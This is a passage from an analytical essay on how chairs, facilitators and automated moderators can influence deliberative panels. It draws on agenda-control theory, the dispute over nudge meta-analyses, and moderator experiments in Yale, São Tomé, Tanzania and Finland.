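Ivanković and Moles raise two difficulties for randomising. Some things are hard to randomise, such as the layout of a park or the way a doctor words a diagnosis. A random draw may also produce a harmful arrangement, such as one that tempts people with a rare iron disorder towards iron-enriched food, and a manager who vetoes the harmful layouts is designing again. Neither difficulty applies when a chair draws the order of three proposals from a hat, since the draw is easy and none of the six orders is dangerous. Ivanković and Moles concede that in some cases one could do without the choice architect. For summaries, the difficulties are serious. A chair could draw one of five summaries from a hat, but somebody has to write all five,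 and if they all leave out the running costs, the one drawn will too.

For a facilitator, foreseeing an effect may also be less bad than wanting it, because a chair makes hundreds of decisions in an evening, whereas a cafeteria layout is only one. Suppose the council's clerk takes over setting the order of discussion. A chair who merely foresaw the library's advantage will accept the change. One who wanted it will look for another way to get it, perhaps by closing the discussion just after someone has praised the library. The two chairs may be impossible to tell apart in a single decision, but they will probably have acted quite differently by the end of the meeting.

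As prediction improves, the revised argument will cover more of a facilitator's decisions. Ivanković and Moles quote the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who writes that once behavioural science explains how people's choices are affected, "intentionality is forced, in a sense". In another footnote they suggest that AI might one day eliminate the role of choice architect, though they think the prospect distant. AI seems at least as likely to extend that role. A company whose software runs panels in hundreds of towns will have the records to predict what each order, prompt and summary tends to do, and will then find it hard to claim that it doesn't know their effects. But the same records would let it look for the arrangement that gives no proposal much of an advantage, which Bill could never do. The company could therefore control the effects without favouring any proposal, though it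 would still have to decide which baseline to measure the advantages against.

### How much does presentation change?

All of this assumes that presentation makes a difference worth worrying about. There is some direct evidence on the order of options. Parmer describes the effect of candidates' positions on ballot papers as small but well documented. A small effect will rarely matter to a panel split eleven to one, but it could easily matter to one split seven to five. Order can also matter without changing anybody's mind, because the sequence of votes sometimes determines the winner when there are three options and majority voting.

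The evidence on choice architecture in general is in dispute. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from more than 200 publications on nudging and reported an average effect of *d* = 0.43. Here *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.43 puts the average nudged person ahead of about 67% of those who were not nudged, compared with 50% if nudging had no effect.

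Two groups of researchers replied a few months later, in papers published together, that the average was far too high. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect than studies that don't, so the average of published results overstates the effect. When Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, the average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They also pointed out that Mertens and colleagues' own corrections had produced averages between 0.08 and 0.31, which the headline figure did not reflect.

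Maier and colleagues found strong evidence that nudges that change the information people receive have an average effect of zero. For nudges that change the structure of the choice, such as its default, the corrected average was 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided. A facilitator's wording is closer to a change in information and her agenda is closer to a change in structure, so on these figures the agenda deserves more suspicion.

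The averages may not mean much, though. Joe, Leif and Uri (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, looked up the food-choice studies with the highest and lowest effect sizes. In the highest (*d* = 3.08), a university cafeteria secretly served 50% larger portions of pasta, and people ate more pasta. The researcher who ran the study told the bloggers that it had not involved nudging at all. In the lowest (*d* = −0.24), an online experiment moved the vegetarian dishes into a separate section of a menu, and fewer people chose them. The average of the two, 1.42, does not describe the effect of either change. Joe and colleagues think such an average is just as meaningless after it is corrected for publication bias.

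The menu experiment also shows why an average close to zero is weak evidence against the premise that presentation changes decisions. Its researchers expected a separate section to put people off vegetarian food, and it did. The meta-analysis counted this result as negative only because it treated choosing vegetarian food as the desired direction. A facilitator who reduces the shelter's votes by listing it under a separate heading has influenced the panel just as much as one who increases them. The premise depends on the size of the effects in either direction, which is hidden when positive and negative effects are added together.

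The size may be considerable. Szaszi and colleagues note that if publication bias is severe, Mertens and colleagues' own estimate puts 95% of the effects within 1.00 of an average of 0.08, so some nudges would work very well and others would backfire badly. They warn that publication bias itself may have caused much of this spread. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* later observed that 91% of the published effects are positive, and that the corrected averages are near zero because the statistical models assume a symmetrical bell curve. Under that assumption, many positive effects imply that a matching number of negative ones went unpublished. That may be right, but the data would look the same if most nudges did almost nothing, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired. The positive effects alone average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

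Those two figures are less reassuring for people who design nudges than they look. The positive half of a bell curve centred on zero has an average of about 0.8 times the standard deviation. The models' standard deviations were about 0.3 and 0.5, which would give averages of 0.24 and 0.40 even if nudges were as likely to backfire as to work. So the figures mostly reflect how widely the effects vary, but that variation is what matters for whether presentation can change decisions. A second method in the same post, which makes no assumption about unpublished negative results, gave an average positive effect of 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60.

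An average effect near zero is a reason not to expect much from a nudge picked blindly from the literature. It is also evidence against reading the second premise as a claim about every choice a facilitator makes, since many of them probably change nothing. But it is weak evidence about the effect of one strong default. If ninety-nine features of a meeting had no effect and the hundredth moved the result by 37 points, as automatic enrolment did, the average effect would be 0.37 of a point. Szaszi and colleagues are pessimistic about nudges but make an exception for defaults. Maier and colleagues' corrected estimate for financial decisions was zero, with no sign that effects varied from study to study. Joe and colleagues find this implausible, because it would mean that a default form of car insurance has no more effect on what drivers buy than a reminder about an honour code has on whether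 borrowers repay.

Unlike employees, who fill in a savings plan form alone or forget to, panel members spend an evening giving reasons. Ivanković and Moles cite the legal scholar Gregory Mitchell's point that asking people for reasons can weaken the effect of wording, but they reply that attention is limited. In their example, a student named Jeff reads posters warning him about cafeteria layouts for several days, then gets busy with exams and goes back to taking whatever is in front of him. Similarly, a panel may argue carefully about the library and never think about why it came first.

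In one respect, a default could matter more to a panel that meets for one evening than to employees, because the panel has no later chance to choose something else. Where employers match contributions, most employees eventually join the savings plan even if they have to sign up, so part of the effect of automatic enrolment is that they join sooner. If the council announces that the money will go to the tax cut unless the residents agree on something else by nine o'clock, the residents who want the tax cut can get it by prolonging the discussion until then.

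## How the order of business can decide the outcome

Suppose the twelve residents have finished talking, and the chair can no longer change anyone's mind. They must give all the money to one proposal. Four of them rank the library first, the shelter second and the tax cut third. Another four prefer the shelter, then the tax cut, then the library. The last four prefer the tax cut, then the library, then the shelter. The chair holds a majority vote between two of the proposals, and the winner then faces the third.

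Eight residents prefer the library to the shelter, eight prefer the shelter to the tax cut, and eight prefer the tax cut to the library. The majority's preferences go round in a circle, although every resident's own ranking is consistent. The decision therefore depends on which pair the chair puts to the vote first:

| First vote | Winner, 8 to 4 | Second vote | Decision, 8 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
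| Library or shelter | Library | Library or tax cut | Tax cut |
| Shelter or tax cut | Shelter | Shelter or library | Library |
| Tax cut or library | Tax cut | Tax cut or shelter | Shelter |

The proposal left out of the first vote wins, so a chair who wants the library need only suggest that the panel vote between the other two first.

Residents who foresee this can vote tactically. If the first vote is between the library and the shelter, the library's supporters know that the library would win but then lose to the tax cut. They do better by voting for the shelter, their second choice, which then beats the tax cut. Tactical voting changes the winner under all three orders, but each order still produces a different winner. The chair who wants the library would now put it against the tax cut first. She has as much power as before, provided she knows whether residents will vote tactically.

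### What Arrow proved

A council that looks for a voting rule without this weakness faces a limit that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. With three or more options, no rule that meets four reasonable conditions can guarantee a group ranking free of cycles. A note in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) lists the conditions. The rule must work whatever rankings people have. If everybody prefers one option to another, the group must too. No single person's ranking may always prevail. And the group's ranking of any two options must depend only on how its members rank those two.

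Many voting rules do not meet the fourth condition. One such rule awards two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. In the panel's cycle, every proposal gets twelve points, so they all tie. In other cases the rule produces a winner, but the winner may depend on what else is on the list. Suppose seven residents prefer the library to the shelter and five prefer the shelter, so the library wins a straight vote. Then somebody adds a larger shelter to the list. The seven rank it last, and the five rank it second, just behind the original. The library now gets 14 points, the original shelter 17 and the larger one 5. The original shelter wins, although nobody has changed their mind about it or the library.

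When a majority prefers some other option to each one on offer, the panel cannot pick a winner by majority preference alone. It also needs something like an order of votes, a casting vote or a lottery. This is the best support for the premise that no presentation is neutral, because in such a cycle every order decides the evening's result. But Arrow's theorem doesn't show that cycles are common, or that a chair has to choose the winner. The council can still draw lots, or fix another tie-breaking rule before anybody knows how the residents will rank the proposals, so nobody has to aim for a particular winner.

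### From three options to any option

With three options, the chair can choose among three results. She may have far more to choose from when the options vary continuously, as they do when a panel divides money. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed this in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). He treated options as points in a space of two or more dimensions, where each voter has a favourite point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Such a space almost never contains a point that no other point can beat. Without one, a chain of majority votes leads from any point to any other. According to *Richard Drummond McKelvey* (Palfrey 2005), the proof contains a procedure that a clever agenda setter could follow. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended the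 result to a much wider range of preferences and showed that the chain can even end at an option that everybody likes less than some alternative.

Two votes are enough to show how this works. Suppose the money currently goes 40% to the library and 30% each to the shelter and the tax cut, and each of the three blocs of four residents cares only about its favourite's share. The chair first proposes 50% for the library, nothing for the shelter and 50% for the tax cut. The library and tax-cut blocs both gain, so the proposal passes by 8 to 4. She then proposes 98% for the library and 1% for each of the others. This also passes by 8 to 4, because the library and shelter blocs both gain. The shelter and tax-cut blocs, eight of the twelve residents, are now far worse off than at the start, although a majority approved both proposals.

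*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) sets out the conditions such a chair needs. She must know everybody's preferences. People must vote for what they prefer at each step, without looking ahead, even when the improvement is as small as the shelter's 1%. She must also be free to make as many proposals as she likes, however much they differ. Finally, the original division must not come back for a final vote, though Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally requires one. If that vote were held, the 98% proposal would lose to the original division by 8 to 4. The most the library could then get, in whole percentage points, would be 69%, with 31% for the shelter and nothing for the tax cut.

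The chair's task also gets harder when people's favourite points are balanced around a centre. Feld and colleagues measure this balance with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the favourite points on either side. When the yolk is small, moving the group towards the centre is easy, but moving it away typically takes an impractically long series of proposals. McKelvey's theorem guarantees that such a series exists, but a panel that must finish by nine o'clock may not have time to complete it.

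### Voters who look ahead

Far-sighted voters can restrain a chair who has to announce her whole series of proposals in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that this protection can disappear if she may choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote.

In their example the chair prefers w to x, x to y and y to z. She has no vote. The three voters have these rankings, best first:

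- z, w, x, y
- x, y, z, w
- y, z, w, x

The group starts at z, which all three voters prefer to w. In each of three rounds, the chair proposes her favorite among the options that a majority prefers to the current one. She proposes y, then x, then w, and each proposal passes.

If far-sighted voters refuse y in the first round, the chair will use the remaining two rounds to move them from z to y and then to x. If they accept y, she will use those rounds to move them to x and then to w. Their first vote is therefore a choice between ending at x and ending at w, and they accept y because two of the three prefer w. They can't choose to stay at z, because a majority would accept y in the next round and nobody can commit that majority to refusing. If the chair had been required to announce her proposals in advance, the best outcome she could have got was x.

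Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the chair always gets her favourite option if every other option has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. She cannot count on it otherwise. In their standard model, this condition almost always holds when the options vary in three or more dimensions, but typically fails with one or two. A chair can therefore gain by bundling separate questions. The condition also holds when a group divides a sum of money, where three rounds are enough under majority rule. A deadline helps the chair too, since in other researchers' models she has much less power when the group can reopen the matter indefinitely.

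This result should worry people who design facilitators more than McKelvey's does, because people usually want a good facilitator to choose each question in light of the last answer, and most meetings have a closing time. But the chair in the model has a preferred outcome and the sole power to make proposals, so a facilitator who lacks either one is in a different position.

### The flying club

The best-known practical demonstration took place in a flying club that was to choose its fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. According to *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978), earlier meetings had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members had strong and conflicting opinions. The two researchers were members with their own views about aeroplanes, and they had a chance to shape the agenda. In an earlier version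 of the work, *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, Levine and Plott (1975) combined this application with a mathematical model and several series of experiments. They concluded that how an agenda groups the options for adoption or elimination is a major factor in what a group chooses, and that the effect is systematic enough to model.

Grouping options can affect the outcome without anybody noticing a contest between particular options. Two opening questions can both sound sensible yet produce different winners if the residents in the original cycle vote for whichever side includes their favourite. If the chair first asks, "Shall we spend the money on a building, or give it back to taxpayers?", the building wins by 8 to 4, and the library then beats the shelter. If she first asks whether the money should go to the library or to people in financial difficulty, meaning the shelter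 or the tax cut, the library is eliminated and the shelter wins.

Plott and Levine wrote cautiously that control through the agenda alone seemed possible "within a range of circumstances" whose boundaries nobody yet knew. Their experiments had severely restricted conversation, and several theories implied that more communication would weaken the agenda's influence. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978), in *Communication and Agenda Influence*, therefore designed an experiment to encourage discussion, but the agenda remained a predominant factor in the group's choice. So discussion does not guarantee protection against agenda control, although an experimental committee that talks before voting is very different from a citizens' panel that spends an evening or a weekend on a subject.

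Chairs with something to gain use their power to set the order of votes. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy ran a laboratory experiment in which chairs decided the order in which committees voted on a known series of proposals. The chairs chose orders that favoured themselves, and the other members punished them only weakly because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did.

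### When the order stops mattering

If the four supporters of the tax cut in the original cycle made the shelter their second choice instead of the library, nobody's first choice would change, but the shelter would now beat both the library and the tax cut by 8 to 4. That would make it a Condorcet winner, an option that no other can beat in a head-to-head majority vote. If people voted sincerely on one pair at a time, the shelter would win whatever order the chair chose.

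She could still get round this by grouping the options. If she first asks the panel to choose between the shelter and "something for everybody", meaning the library or the tax cut, eight residents will see their favourite in the second group. The shelter is eliminated, and the tax cut then beats the library. The library's supporters could prevent this by looking ahead and voting for the shelter. But a Condorcet winner is safe from the order of votes only if each vote is between two individual options.

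The new rankings have a pattern that political scientists call single-peaked. The options can be placed on a line, with the library on the left, the shelter in the middle and the tax cut on the right, so that every resident has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction. When one line fits everybody, majority preferences cannot form a cycle, and with an odd number of voters the favourite of the median, or middle, voter is a Condorcet winner. This holds even if people disagree about which option is best, as long as they rank the options as if they agreed on what the disagreement was about.

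List and colleagues tested whether deliberation produces this pattern, using thirteen issues from nine Deliberative Polls. They measured the largest proportion of participants whose rankings fit a single line, which is 1 when everyone's rankings fit. With three options and no ties, the proportion is at least two-thirds, which is its value for the panel's original cycle. It rose by an average of 0.101 between the surveys before and after deliberation. The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, came when residents of the New Haven area discussed how their towns should share property-tax revenue. The average rise was 0.147 among participants who knew more about the subject at the end and 0.052 among those who knew less.

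Growing agreement about the best option does not explain the rise, because agreement on first choices fell in nine of the thirteen cases. The rise also does not seem to come from what people read or heard before they arrived. The New Haven organisers had half the participants discuss the local airport first and the other half discuss tax revenue first. In both halves, most or all of the rise on tax revenue came while they were discussing it.

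On the three most prominent issues, however, which included the British monarchy and whether Australia should become a republic, the average change was −0.006, probably because people had already thought about them. Deliberation therefore protected least against cycles on the subjects where a chair might be most tempted to exploit one.

In the same data, the danger seems to have been small even before deliberation, since List and colleagues report a Condorcet winner for all thirteen issues both before and after it. Several researchers have argued that cycles are rare in practice, but others dispute this. If three voters each picked one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, they would form a cycle in only 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%. That figure rises with more voters and more options, but real preferences are usually less random. In eight of the thirteen cases, though,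 the Condorcet winner changed between the start and end of deliberation, so whatever happened during those weekends changed the winner far more often than the order of pairwise votes could have.

How much the chair can influence the outcome by ordering the votes therefore depends on the group's preferences. In a perfect three-way cycle, she can make any of the options win. But if there is a Condorcet winner and members vote sincerely in pairwise votes, that option wins in any order. So the agenda does not always decide the outcome, but when there is a cycle, the chair does more than put the questions to a vote.

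Single-peaked preferences also don't show who chose the line. Suppose a facilitator says the original disagreement is about how far the council should go beyond essential services. The library goes furthest, the shelter is in the middle, and the tax cut goes least far. If the tax-cut supporters adjust their second choice to fit, the shelter wins. Suppose instead that she says it is about how many people should benefit. The shelter helps a few, the library many and the tax cut everyone, so the library is now in the middle. If the shelter's supporters adjust their second choice to fit, the library wins. Each summary ends the cycle by changing four people's second choices, but they produce different winners. In List and colleagues' data, the line that fitted the most people also changed during deliberation in most cases. That may reflect what participants learned from one another, but a briefing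 paper that treats migration as an economic question could have a similar effect.

### Who writes the options

In most of the cases so far, the options had already been proposed. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, studied an agenda setter who writes the only proposal. Voters can accept it or fall back on the status quo, which might be last year's spending or no spending at all. The law, rather than the setter, generally determines this fallback.

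This power remains even when preferences are single-peaked. Suppose the residents are deciding only what percentage of the money the library should get, and each prefers whichever figure is closer to their own. Five want less than 40%, two want exactly 40%, and five want more. If anyone may propose a figure, 40% beats every other figure. But suppose only the clerk may propose one, and the library gets nothing if the panel rejects it. Everyone who wants 40% or more would rather have 79% than nothing, so the clerk can get 79% with at least seven votes. If the fallback were 30%, the most she could get, in whole percentages, would be 49%. In both cases there is a single, honest vote, so the clerk's power doesn't come from the order of votes.

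Software that drafts the options has the same kind of power, whether or not it is designed to favour one of them. The Habermas Machine, for example, writes group statements and then holds a simulated election among them. However fair the election is, a statement that the software never drafted cannot win. Letting any participant add an option would weaken this power, but under a points system it would also let a resident who wants the original shelter propose a larger one.

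## What experiments show about human facilitators

Many facilitators can influence a panel only through how they run its conversation. They have no power over what it votes on, unlike a clerk who writes the only proposal or a chair who picks the order of votes. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, measured how far a moderator can move a vote by speaking in favour of one side.

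### Moderators who took sides

Their experiment took place in 2007 in a politics course at Yale, where 107 students decided some of their coursework by majority vote. They first chose between writing three short papers and one short paper plus a long one. Then they chose between a single final exam on the whole course and two exams on different parts of it. Both results bound the whole class, and the students did not know they were in a study. They met in 24 groups of four to six, discussed each question for fifteen minutes and then voted by secret ballot.

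A graduate student moderated each group. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned moderators to stay neutral or to support a particular option. The partisan moderators read out three short statements, one each at the beginning, middle and end. For example, one who supported the long paper began by saying, as a tip from experience, that having ideas is the hardest part of writing and that the short paper could serve as a draft of the long one, so students would need only one idea instead of three. Beyond reading these statements, the partisan moderators could only nod when students agreed with them and shake their heads when students did not. They later told the researchers that the script had left them feeling paralysed.

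Under neutral moderators, 83% of students voted for the short papers and 17% for the long one. Support for the short papers rose by 14 percentage points when moderators argued for them, and support for the long paper rose by 20.5 points when moderators argued for it. On the second question, 94% of students with neutral moderators voted for two exams and 6% for one. Support for two exams fell by about 20 points when moderators argued for a single exam. When moderators argued for two exams, nobody voted for the single exam, a change of 6 points.

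The moderators seem to have been better at helping the unpopular options, but the popular ones had little room to grow: the short papers could have gained at most 17 points, and the two exams at most 6. This also makes the effects on the popular options hard to distinguish from chance. The 14-point shift was significant only at the 10% level. When Spada and Vreeland adjusted for the students' preferences before the discussion, it fell to 7 points, which could easily be luck. The 20.5-point shift remained significant in every version of their analysis. But they treat the 107 students as independent, although the members of each group heard the same moderator and one another. The evidence is closer to 24 observations than to 107, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than they report.

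All these results are about moderators who take sides. The neutral moderators were the baseline, so the experiment could not have detected any effect they had themselves, such as everybody becoming keener on short papers because a graduate student was present. Spada and Vreeland cite a 2005 experiment by Fulwider that compared groups with and without a moderator. Opinions were more likely to change in the groups that had one, which is evidence of influence but not of steering.

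The Yale experiment also doesn't show why the students changed their votes, because each script combined an endorsement with an argument. Some students may have been persuaded by the argument that three papers need three ideas, which is how people in a deliberation should change their minds. Others may have switched because the moderator seemed to know best. Laboratory experiments by Park in 2012, cited by Spada and Vreeland, found that moderators were more persuasive when participants saw them as more expert, so deference may explain part of the shift.

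The overall result hid most of the moderators' influence, so a council that looked only at the total vote would have had little reason to suspect them. If half the moderators had supported each side of the first question, the long paper would have gained 20.5 points in some groups and lost 14 in others, a net gain of (20.5 − 14) ÷ 2 = 3.25 points. That would not have changed the decision, because 83% of the students started on the other side. Spada and Vreeland report that their balanced design did not affect either final result.

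Spada and Vreeland think their experiment understates what partisan moderators do elsewhere. In early 2009, one of them attended weekly meetings of the council that helps set the city budget in Porto Alegre, Brazil. Moderators there interrupted people, shouted, arranged the agenda to suit themselves and warned that critics of the city government would get no money for their projects. Such threats are coercion, and moderators who make them can't plausibly claim only to facilitate. The Yale experiment is a more useful warning for a council with polite moderators, because three prepared remarks and some nodding were enough to shift about a fifth of the votes.

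### A rule about turns

A second comparison in the same experiment is more relevant to neutral facilitators. The researchers randomly assigned some groups a strict speaking rule. Everyone got a chance to speak before anyone could speak twice, and the moderator cut off people who went over their time. The other groups could talk as they liked.

In the first discussion, support for the long paper was 17 points higher in groups with the strict rule, whichever side the moderator was on. That is nearly as much as the long paper gained when a moderator argued for it three times. The rule names no option and applies to everyone equally, so it is neutral in both aim and treatment. It probably helped the long paper because the few students who wanted it were sure to be heard. Griffith, Fuller and Northcraft had warned that facilitators may bias a result unintentionally, and a rule like this could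 do so even if the facilitator applied it perfectly.

Whether the rule steers a discussion depends on what it is compared with, as it did for the chair who invited a silent resident to speak. If the rule regularly helps whichever option is less popular, it steers compared with open discussion. But a council might reasonably think the open discussions were biased, because the majority could use up the fifteen minutes.

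One result from 24 groups is weak evidence, and it was not repeated in the second discussion, where the strict rule made no significant difference to support for the less popular exam. Spada and Vreeland suggest that the single exam had too few supporters for the rule to help. They also mention an experiment in which Farrar and colleagues (2009) compared active moderators with passive ones, none of whom expressed opinions. It found no robust differences in participants' final opinions. So neutral conduct can probably change a vote, but it doesn't do so reliably.

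### A third of the variation

The discussion leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off central Africa, were freer than the Yale moderators. The country held public meetings nationwide about its economic priorities, including how to use oil revenue. Public officials and leaders of civil society groups ran the meetings, and the organisers randomly assigned leaders to meetings. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) found in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* that, on many questions, who led a meeting explained more than a third of the variation in what the meetings concluded.

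"Variation" here means variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose Ann chairs two council panels, which give the library 33% and 47% of the money, and Bob chairs two that give it 43% and 57%. The mean of the four is 45%, and their distances from it are −12, 2, −2 and 12, so the variance is (144 + 4 + 4 + 144) ÷ 4 = 74. If we replace each result with the average for its chair, which is 40% for Ann and 50% for Bob, each is 5 points from the mean, so the variance is 25. The chairs therefore explain 25 ÷ 74, or 34%, of the variation. This means that the gap between Ann and Bob is large compared with the other differences between panels, not that they made a third of the decisions or controlled a third of the money.

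Chance can produce a share like this too. If 35 leaders with no influence each ran four meetings, their averages would still differ by luck, and the leaders would appear to explain, on average, 34 ÷ 139, or about 24%, of the variation. Humphreys and colleagues used a test that allows for this. After accounting for differences between locations, they found significant leader effects on nine of twelve questions at the 10% level and on seven at the 5% level. Luck alone would be expected to produce about one significant result at each level.

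In a note on how to read the share, Humphreys and colleagues imagine groups choosing between two options. Left alone, a group picks the first option with probability *q*. A fraction *α* of leaders want that option, and a leader who dislikes the group's choice can reverse it with probability *β*. The first option then wins with overall probability *p* = (1 − *β*)*q* + *αβ*, and the share of variance that leaders explain is

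*R² = α(1 − α)β² ÷ p(1 − p).*

Under these assumptions, *R²* is never larger than *β*. So if leaders explain a third of the variance, they can reverse at least a third of the results they dislike.

The true figure may be well above that minimum. Suppose that half the leaders favour the shelter and that half the panels would choose it if left alone. The formula then reduces to *R² = β²*, so a share of one third requires a *β* of about 0.58. Panels would choose the shelter in 79% of the meetings run by leaders who want it and 21% of those run by leaders who don't. Leaders would dislike half the choices panels would make if left alone and reverse 58% of those, which would change about 29% of all decisions.

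But the model assumes that leaders differ only in what they want. In São Tomé they also differed in age and sex. The leader's sex explained 10 to 20% of the variation in leaders' average results on two questions, and age did on two others. People may talk differently in front of an older man whatever he hopes they will decide, so he could influence them without trying to. According to Spada and Vreeland, Humphreys and colleagues found evidence that groups leaned towards their leaders' opinions. But Humphreys's team recorded those opinions a week after the meetings, so the groups might have persuaded the leaders. Humphreys and colleagues thought this explanation convoluted but could not rule it out.

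The leaders both ran the discussion and reported its conclusions, and Humphreys and colleagues suggest that later experiments should separate the two roles. A leader who argued well, one whose presence kept opponents quiet and one who wrote down the wrong answer would all produce the same figures. Surveys of participants' private opinions found a significant change in the average on only one question, the preferred tax rate. This is weak evidence that leaders mostly affected what groups said, or were reported to have said, because leaders who pulled their groups in opposite directions would also leave the average unchanged.

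### Facilitators in Tanzania

Nine years later, the organisers of a Deliberative Poll in Tanzania set out to avoid such effects. In April 2015 they brought 370 randomly chosen adults to Dar es Salaam for two days to discuss how to use the large reserves of natural gas the country had found, and the money from them. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) describes the precautions. The organisers trained and supervised the facilitators, and told them to encourage people to speak and never to give their own views. As in other Deliberative Polls, participants received balanced briefing materials and did not have to reach agreement, and interviewers later asked each of them privately for an opinion.

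The organisers randomly divided the participants into 25 groups of about fifteen and reshuffled them once. They had surveyed the facilitators beforehand, so the researchers could check whether people whose facilitator favoured a policy ended up favouring it more. On an index of support for each policy, each additional point of support from a facilitator raised participants' support by 0.023 points, with a standard error of 0.026. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.07, which is narrow enough to suggest that facilitators did little to win participants over to their own opinions.

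A facilitator can also influence a group in ways unrelated to her opinions, for instance by letting the first speaker set the topic. Sandefur and colleagues tested for this less directly, by checking whether the groups' final opinions differed by more than chance, and found that they did not, but this test is weaker. In groups of fifteen, chance alone makes the group averages vary by one-fifteenth of the variance among individuals. If facilitators explained a third of the variation between groups, as the leaders did in São Tomé, they would add half as much variance as chance does, or one-thirtieth of the variance among individuals. A test on 25 groups might well miss an effect of that size. Yet such an effect would mean that a typical facilitator moved a group by 0.18 standard deviations, when the whole event increased support for exporting gas by only 0.27.

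The researchers also compared facilitators' opinions with two reports on each discussion, one by the facilitator and one by an independent note-taker. They expected that a biased facilitator might silence opponents or exaggerate support for her own side. They conclude that neither happened, but their table includes a result they do not discuss. In one of the two sets of reports, the more a facilitator favoured a policy, the less group support was recorded for it. The coefficient is −0.349 with a standard error of 0.113, which is hard to attribute to chance. The table and the text differ on whether the facilitators or the note-takers wrote these reports.

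If the facilitators wrote the reports, they may have overcorrected in trying to be fair, or a facilitator who strongly supported exports may have found a mildly supportive group disappointing and described it as opposed. Either way, a report that leans away from its author's opinion is still biased. The bias did no harm in Tanzania because nobody used the reports to establish what participants thought, but in São Tomé the leaders' reports were the outcome.

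This difference probably best explains the contrast between the two studies. Private interviews prevent a facilitator from misreporting a group's conclusion, and they let people who kept quiet in front of the facilitator give their real opinions. Training and instructions may also have helped, but the organisers used all their precautions in every group, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Scripts alone do not protect against steering, since the Yale moderators followed the tightest scripts in any of these studies and their effect came from what the scripts contained.

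Timing may also matter. The Tanzanian interviews took place weeks after the event, and Humphreys and colleagues note that a leader's influence might wear off almost as soon as a discussion ends. That would help anyone who wants to know what the public thinks after reflection, but not a council panel that votes right after the chair's last remark.

The Tanzanian event still changed opinions. Compared with non-participants, participants became more favourable to exporting gas and spending the proceeds on health and education, and less favourable to handing out the money in cash. People who had only watched the organisers' half-hour film about the gas learned from it but did not significantly change their opinions on policy. Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation itself caused the shifts. But the deliberation included two days of questions to panels of experts, which the organisers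 had chosen and which were the same for every group. If those experts pushed every group in the same direction, comparing the groups would not reveal it.

### Replacing the moderator with software

Herne and Grönlund's *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* describes an experiment in Finland that compared human moderators with an automated one. A "citizens' parliament" of 671 people, organised as a Deliberative Poll, discussed two citizens' initiatives on drugs and two on the price and taxation of fuel. The researchers randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on an online platform with automated moderation. The rest of the procedure was the same for everyone.

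Opinions moved in the same direction in all three conditions. Lovio says in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, a news report by the innovation fund Sitra, that support for legalising cannabis rose and support for cutting fuel taxes fell. Herne and Grönlund report slight differences in how far opinions moved, but conclude that the type of moderation did not affect the outcome. Automated moderation is much cheaper, which Herne considers a good reason to use it.

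The finding of "no difference" is stronger evidence against a large effect of the moderator than against a small one, which could still decide a close vote. If the three conditions were equally large, each had about 224 people, and a simple comparison of average opinions in two of them would have a margin of error of roughly 0.19 standard deviations. Allowing for people in the same group influencing each other would widen that margin, while adjusting for initial opinions would narrow it.

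The Finnish result helps with a puzzle that Spada and Vreeland raise. In laboratory experiments without moderators, discussion often makes groups more extreme, but in Deliberative Polls it usually does not. Spada and Vreeland wonder whether professional moderators cause the difference. These moderators often have training in conflict resolution and want participants to enjoy themselves, so they might discourage polarisation without meaning to. In Finland, however, opinions also became less polarised under the automated moderator, which has no such motive. If moderation prevents polarisation, the cause is more likely to be something that human and automated moderators both do, such as sharing out speaking time. The briefings and the experts are equally plausible causes.

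Another comparison between people and software, from Japan, is much less informative. Siu and Wakao's *Effectiveness of Deliberation Using AI-Assisted Online Platform* compares the quality of discussion in transcripts from a 2020 poll on solar energy in Tokyo, which used Stanford's automated moderator, and a 2012 in-person poll on national energy policy. The study was not designed to isolate the moderator's effect on opinions, and it could not have done so because the polls took place eight years apart, with different participants and questions.

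The organisers in Finland had expected much of what they found. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues hypothesised in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?* that opinions would become less polarised and on average more progressive, and that the three types of moderation would not differ. Predicting this shift doesn't mean they wanted it, and people may have changed their minds about cannabis because of what they learned. But organisers who can foresee which way a format will move opinions are in much the same position as the chair who has read the records. They cannot defend the format merely by pointing out that the moderators were impartial.

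A council could use most of the Tanzanian precautions in its own panels. If residents vote by secret ballot, the chair cannot misreport the result. If the vote doesn't have to be unanimous, she has less reason to press the last few residents to agree. If the council assigns chairs by lot, nobody can pick a supporter of the library to chair the most important panel. These measures can make the choice of chair matter less, but they don't change what all the panels share, such as the briefing paper, the choice of experts and the rule about turns.

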